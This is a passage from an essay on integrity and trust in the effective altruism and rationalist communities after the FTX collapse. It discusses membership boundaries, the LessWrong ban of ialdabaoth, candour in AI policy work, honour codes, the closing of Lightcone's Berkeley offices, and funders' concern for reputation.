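Someone at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, argued on LessWrong that EA decays partly because it does not enforce a boundary between members and outsiders. They noted that very successful religions demanded all kinds of sacrifice. With a formal boundary, people might apply, accept a code of conduct and risk expulsion for breaking it. A stranger at a meetup could no longer claim to represent the movement, and leaders could revoke someone's membership after a scandal.

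A critic of EA's recruiting agreed that trying to welcome everyone had lowered EA's standards, but was torn about this remedy. The critic replied that strict tests of belonging cut a movement off from useful work done elsewhere, and that they attract people who badly want approval while putting off thoughtful people who have other options. If members are "only as good as" their last three months, nobody can rest or recover from burnout without risking their standing.

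A membership boundary could also add to the credibility it is meant to protect from misuse. Suppose 5% of applicants are low-integrity actors, and the admissions process rejects half of them and a tenth of the honest applicants. Low-integrity actors would still make up about 2.8% of members. They could now cite their membership, and outsiders would probably trust it far more than the reduction justified. Bankman-Fried, a committed donor who had worked at the Centre, would have passed almost any test of dedication. Tests of sacrifice would also add to the pressure to prove commitment, which Habryka thinks can drive groups to extremes.

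Somebody would have to run the admissions process, and few people want to. The person from Manifund suggested that effective altruists elect a president, who would have real power and answer to the members. Another commenter replied that people would argue bitterly about who could vote, and might elect someone whom the organisations with money and mailing lists could ignore. Leaders of existing organisations have mostly avoided the role. In the near future, people are likely to enforce boundaries only around particular things, such as a forum, a conference or a grant programme.

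### The LessWrong ban

The moderators of LessWrong enforced a boundary of this kind when they banned ialdabaoth in December 2019. Vaniver justified the ban by the risk that ialdabaoth's writing posed to readers, and did not rule on the allegations of misconduct. Much of the writing was about status, power and social life, and some of it seemed designed to make readers easier to exploit or less likely to object to his behaviour. Vaniver compared the site to a trading fund that receives a proposal from a convicted fraudster, and should doubt both the proposal and its own ability to spot the trap.

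Vaniver worried most about people who set themselves up as teachers at the edge of a community. They benefit from its good name, which attracts newcomers, but avoid the scrutiny that people at the centre face. A ban interrupts their use of the community's credibility before anyone has endorsed them.

Many commenters on *ialdabaoth is banned* doubted the stated reason for the ban. Zack M. Davis asked whether the moderators would have banned someone equally manipulative whom nobody had accused of a sex crime. One person who had discussed the ban said the moderators probably would not have, nor would they have banned an accused man whose way of arguing was fine. Another commenter thought people had objected to ialdabaoth's arguments only after the accusations, although someone else had distrusted him from their first meetings. Davis wanted the moderators to say so if the accusations had motivated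 the ban.

Davis's broader objection was that the argument assumes that the people at the centre of the community can be trusted. Vaniver wanted the community to have an "immune system" that could act against manipulative people before they had clear victims. Davis feared that high-ranking members would use it to silence rivals and whistleblowers by calling them bad thinkers. He preferred something closer to a court, in which named accusers tell their stories and everyone can weigh them, and he thought this was what had worked against ialdabaoth. Vaniver answered that the stories had mattered less than the private conversations they prompted, and that moderators need some powers they could abuse. For example, moderators have to delete spam, but they could also delete criticism by calling it spam.

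The FTX case supports Davis on this point, because the most trusted people at the centre of the community were the ones vouching for Bankman-Fried. But Davis's proposed court would not have helped much, since the witnesses were afraid to speak. A website can ban someone on evidence that would not justify getting them fired, because a mistaken ban does limited harm. The person can still write elsewhere, and others can read the moderators' reasons and disagree.

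Enforcement takes a lot of time. Vaniver estimated the work on the announcement at 10 to 20 hours, and thought a full account of what ialdabaoth had done wrong would take another 20. That account might also have misled readers, since Vaniver could not quote private conversations without permission. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka reports spending about 100 hours almost every year for roughly seven years trying to teach one user to comment in a way he thought good for the site, then banning the user for three years. That dispute was about commenting, not fraud.

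### Endorsing only what one has checked

Anyone who praises a person or organisation could make a habit of saying what they have and haven't checked, which requires no committee. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill could have answered that Bankman-Fried gave generously to causes they both cared about, but that he had never examined the business. The next person would then know what the endorsement was based on, which the funders in the earlier example could not see.

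The habit would be new to many people. Ben Pace, who works with Habryka at Lightcone, recalled an EA conference that encouraged people to list their areas of expertise. One person listed the risk of biological disasters after less than a year in the community and with a background in a different field. Pace also thought sincere effective altruists often called a person or project "high impact" when, on reflection, they would not know whether it did more good than harm.

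Precise praise is easy for the speaker, but it may put an honest founder at a disadvantage, because a careful reference reads like a warning when everyone else's are glowing. The habit works best where many people adopt it at once. A large funder could bring that about by asking every referee what they saw themselves and what they heard from others.

### Candour with officials

This choice is harder for people who lobby governments. In the 2023 dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka and someone who had moved to Washington to work on AI policy discuss how openly people like them should talk about their beliefs and friends.

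The policy worker had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned human extinction. Explaining how AI could cause extinction also took a long time, so it was tempting to mention the risk briefly and then talk about terrorists or hostile governments, which are real concerns and easier to follow. The policy worker thought this misled officials by hiding which danger mattered most to the speaker and by sounding too calm for someone who believed that everyone might die.

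Habryka sympathised with people who leave out a long explanation, but not with people who hide their connections. He said several effective altruists in Washington had told him that members recruited each other into important policy jobs, asked each other to keep their friendships quiet, and punished those who didn't. He gave no names, and nobody accused of this takes part in the dialogue. The policy worker had seen a milder form of this outside Washington, when people in the field asked for help playing down their friendship.

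Such secrecy makes a respectability cascade harder to stop, because an official who hears the same advice from three apparently unconnected people will think they reached it independently. If they disclose their connections, the official can take those into account. Habryka also thought the FTX fraud was so large that it gave the public good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He feared that if people found out by themselves, they might turn on everyone with ties to EA, as in the McCarthy era.

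The policy worker argued that much of the stigma was unfair because journalists tended to report the link to FTX and leave out the years of serious thought about AI risk. Habryka replied that disagreeing with someone's concerns does not justify hiding facts that would raise those concerns. He would make exceptions for people at risk of persecution, such as dissidents or gay people in hostile societies.

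The policy worker settled on a reasonable rule for affiliations: people should answer honestly if asked, never ask others to play down a connection, and otherwise feel free not to mention it. This rule has fewer drawbacks than Habryka's full openness and would prevent the worst deception. Its drawbacks may also be smaller than people in Washington expect. Politico had recently published articles about EA's influence there, and the policy worker thought the publicity had so far done very little to block anyone's work.

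### Ordinary honesty and designed rules

The case for stricter honesty in EA is older than FTX. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, written during a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compares trust to a shared water supply. One person who dumps rubbish in it does little damage, but everyone is tempted to do the same, and together they can ruin it. A member who lies also damages the community's reputation, which is worth more than their own. The essay therefore argues that members should be more honest than common-sense morality requires and avoid true but misleading statements.

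Its main example, which Tsipursky had also cited, is that GiveWell's founders praised the organisation online without disclosing their connection to it. After they were found out, they apologised publicly, told every existing donor and described the episode on a page about GiveWell's mistakes, and this openness limited the damage. Honesty also helps people catch one another's errors. If you persuade a hundred people with your real reasons and turn out to be wrong, some of them might notice the mistake, which none of them could do if you had persuaded them with a lie.

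The essay proposes an honour code and cites a study by Lisa Shu and colleagues in which people who declared that they would be honest behaved more honestly. This is weak support, because in 2021 a journal retracted Shu and colleagues' best-known paper on signed honesty statements after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. The Centre's 2017 guiding principles already resembled such a code, and they did not prevent the fraud at FTX. A code mostly helps people who want to follow it, although it may also give a nervous colleague a rule to cite when raising a concern.

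Anna Salamon argues in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) that nobody can reliably predict the effects of large actions case by case, so groups need simple ethical rules, much as programmers need standard ways of organising code. Her example is a postal service that has to stay honest for decades. It would need a purpose that everyone understands, fair promotion, performance figures that many people can check, and a policy that protects whistleblowers. It would reward people who report false figures and publicly punish those who produce them. Such a service can survive a few bad actors without having to identify them in advance.

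Salamon is also interested in rules that let people follow two principles at once. The campaign against drunk driving succeeded partly because the idea of a "designated driver" gave people a way to drink with friends and still get home safely. EA has a similar conflict between assuming good faith and warning newcomers. Routine checks could reconcile the two, because asking a founder for their accounts isn't insulting if every founder is asked.

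Her own examples also show how a good rule can go wrong. She praises "earning to give" because the phrase makes it easy for effective altruists to approve wholeheartedly of people who work in finance. The phrase made it just as easy to approve of Bankman-Fried, since it doesn't specify how someone should earn the money. Commenters thought she had not shown that good rules, rather than other factors, explained why some institutions succeed. One noted that consensus against cigarettes, leaded petrol and drunk driving came only after obvious and enormous harm, despite earlier evidence. FTX may have done enough harm to persuade people to check donors, but no comparable disaster has made them check researchers or AI companies.

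### Does the community have unusual integrity?

These cultural remedies would be less urgent if AI safety people were already unusually honest. In November 2025, someone on LessWrong said they were proud to belong to the community as long as it kept to high standards of integrity and honour. A critic replied that it had no particular claim to either. When asked to compare it with other groups, the critic said that anyone dealing with AI safety people should be more suspicious of them than of political parties, religions, universities or ordinary companies, and that only AI companies and the US military warranted more suspicion.

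This ranking is surprising, and others said so. Politicians are famous for lying, and one participant had spent ten years in the community without seeing members plan how to manipulate people's beliefs. The critic explained the ranking by saying that religions and parties make many false claims but put little skill into convincing any one person, whereas AI safety people are clever and determined, and many accept that a good enough outcome can justify deception.

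The critic's main examples were FTX and Leverage Research. The participant with ten years' experience answered that both were extreme cases and did not show that such planning was routine. The critic agreed that they did not show how common it was. The two also disagreed about who belongs to the community. The critic estimated that about half its members work for AI companies, so leaving those companies out makes the rest look better. Another participant thought self-deception explained more than deliberate lying, because people question a claim less once they see that it helps their cause.

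Nobody in the exchange had data, and the ranking is only one experienced person's impression. Testing it would require something like a record of broken promises across comparable groups. But there is a case for checking people even if AI safety people are more honest than average, because a dishonest person gains more by joining a group with a good name than by joining one that everybody already distrusts.

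### Closing the Berkeley offices

Lightcone chose a more drastic remedy and stopped providing its services to the community. In March 2023 it closed the Berkeley offices it had opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk, EA and related projects. About 500 to 600 people had used the offices, counting guests and people who came to parties. Each month, the offices cost about $70,000 in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time, a total of $110,000 before the cost of Lightcone's own staff.

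In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka writes that he had always assumed the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping all of it would do good. He had doubted this before FTX failed, and the collapse made his doubts much stronger. He thought FTX was unusual in its size but not its causes, because he saw similar carelessness about honesty in much of the community. He also suspected that many people called their work both alignment and capabilities research because this made them look good to both groups. He worried that warnings about AI had mostly made people keener to build it.

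Lightcone's admission rules had made it part of a respectability cascade. Pace said the team admitted people whose work it respected, and also people in good standing in the wider community, such as those with major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. For the last year, he had relied mostly on good standing. A grant from FTX could therefore help someone get a desk, and others in the building would assume that Lightcone had judged the person's work. Pace increasingly doubted that people admitted for their standing cared about ethics or had done anything great. One person he interviewed said they often could not tell whether a newcomer was curious about research or was trying to work out what the community rewarded.

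The team also kept people out for how they behaved socially. Pace's rules excluded anyone who had broken important norms, such as by lying or committing sexual assault, but also those who lacked basic social skills or whom many people found scary. Habryka wrote that he had given in to strong pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward, which he thought "was probably a terrible mistake". Awkwardness is easy to notice but is poor evidence of dishonesty, so excluding people for it removed useful people without offering much protection.

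Closing the offices ended Lightcone's implied endorsement of everyone who used them. It also took desks from honest researchers, including the staff of three organisations based there. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of those organisations and 13 other users. He learned of more benefits than he had known about, and became more hopeful about building something similar again.

One EA defender, a philosopher at Oxford when the movement began, objected that Lightcone was blaming the wrong people. The defender said that the Centre and MacAskill had helped save many lives through global health charities, and that if warnings about AI had sped up its development, as Lightcone feared, the rationalists' own organisations had probably done more of the damage. Someone else replied that Lightcone had complained only that MacAskill's career benefited from its work although he didn't share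 its values. But the defender was right that leaving EA would not free the rationalists from problems they had helped create. Habryka suspected that he partly just disliked seeing his social world become more professional, and was finding clever reasons to justify that dislike.

A reader later asked why Lightcone had closed one space and then put its effort into Lighthaven, a larger venue in Berkeley. Habryka's team answered that it now charged for most things, which made people less likely to flatter it. Lighthaven mainly hosts events and gives lasting access to only 10 or 20 people, whom the team is happy to support, while the old offices gave it to more than 100. Charging helps because renting someone a room implies much less approval than giving them one, although a wealthy fraudster can still pay.

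### When protecting a reputation backfires

Communities most often respond to a scandal by protecting their good name. This can make a cascade harder to stop, because the easiest way to look trustworthy is to remove evidence to the contrary.

Habryka wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that several influential people had asked him to delete posts or comments on LessWrong, or to threaten their authors with moderation. The subjects were whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, and increasing human intelligence. None of those who complained had first posted a counterargument. Habryka thought most such requests were about reputation, although he gives only his own side. If he had removed the criticism of OpenAI, newcomers deciding whether to work there would have seen more agreement than existed.

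He has made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy. In a podcast interview, he said that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what the staff could fund. He said a project that posed little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could still go unfunded if the low risk was not obvious, because the staff had too little contact with Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, to argue for exceptions.

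The hosts called the interview "pretty one sided". They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead, which the hosts read out at the end. An EA Forum commenter thought Habryka had misunderstood the motive, and that Moskovitz had cut ties with Lightcone and the rationalist community mainly because he considered some of the views and actions there racist and did not want to be responsible for supporting them. If so, calling this a concern about reputation would turn a moral disagreement into an accusation of cowardice. The commenter admitted knowing little of the background, and described Habryka as believing that he puts truth ahead of appearances while his critics do the reverse. Habryka has an interest in the question because his organisation lost a major donor.

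Moskovitz is entitled to refuse to pay for work he would be ashamed to defend, and a donor who considers how a grant will look may avoid some bad ones. But if Habryka is right about the lack of contact, staff would have rejected some good projects without anyone weighing their merits. Open Philanthropy could address this by telling rejected applicants whether it objected to their conduct, their ideas or the likely press coverage.

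Checking someone's conduct and worrying about their image can both lead a funder to refuse a grant, but they exclude different people. In early 2022, Bankman-Fried had famous investors, respected philosophers and a Super Bowl advertisement, so a funder concerned only with appearances would have welcomed an association with him. The same funder might well have turned away the awkward researchers whom Habryka regrets excluding.
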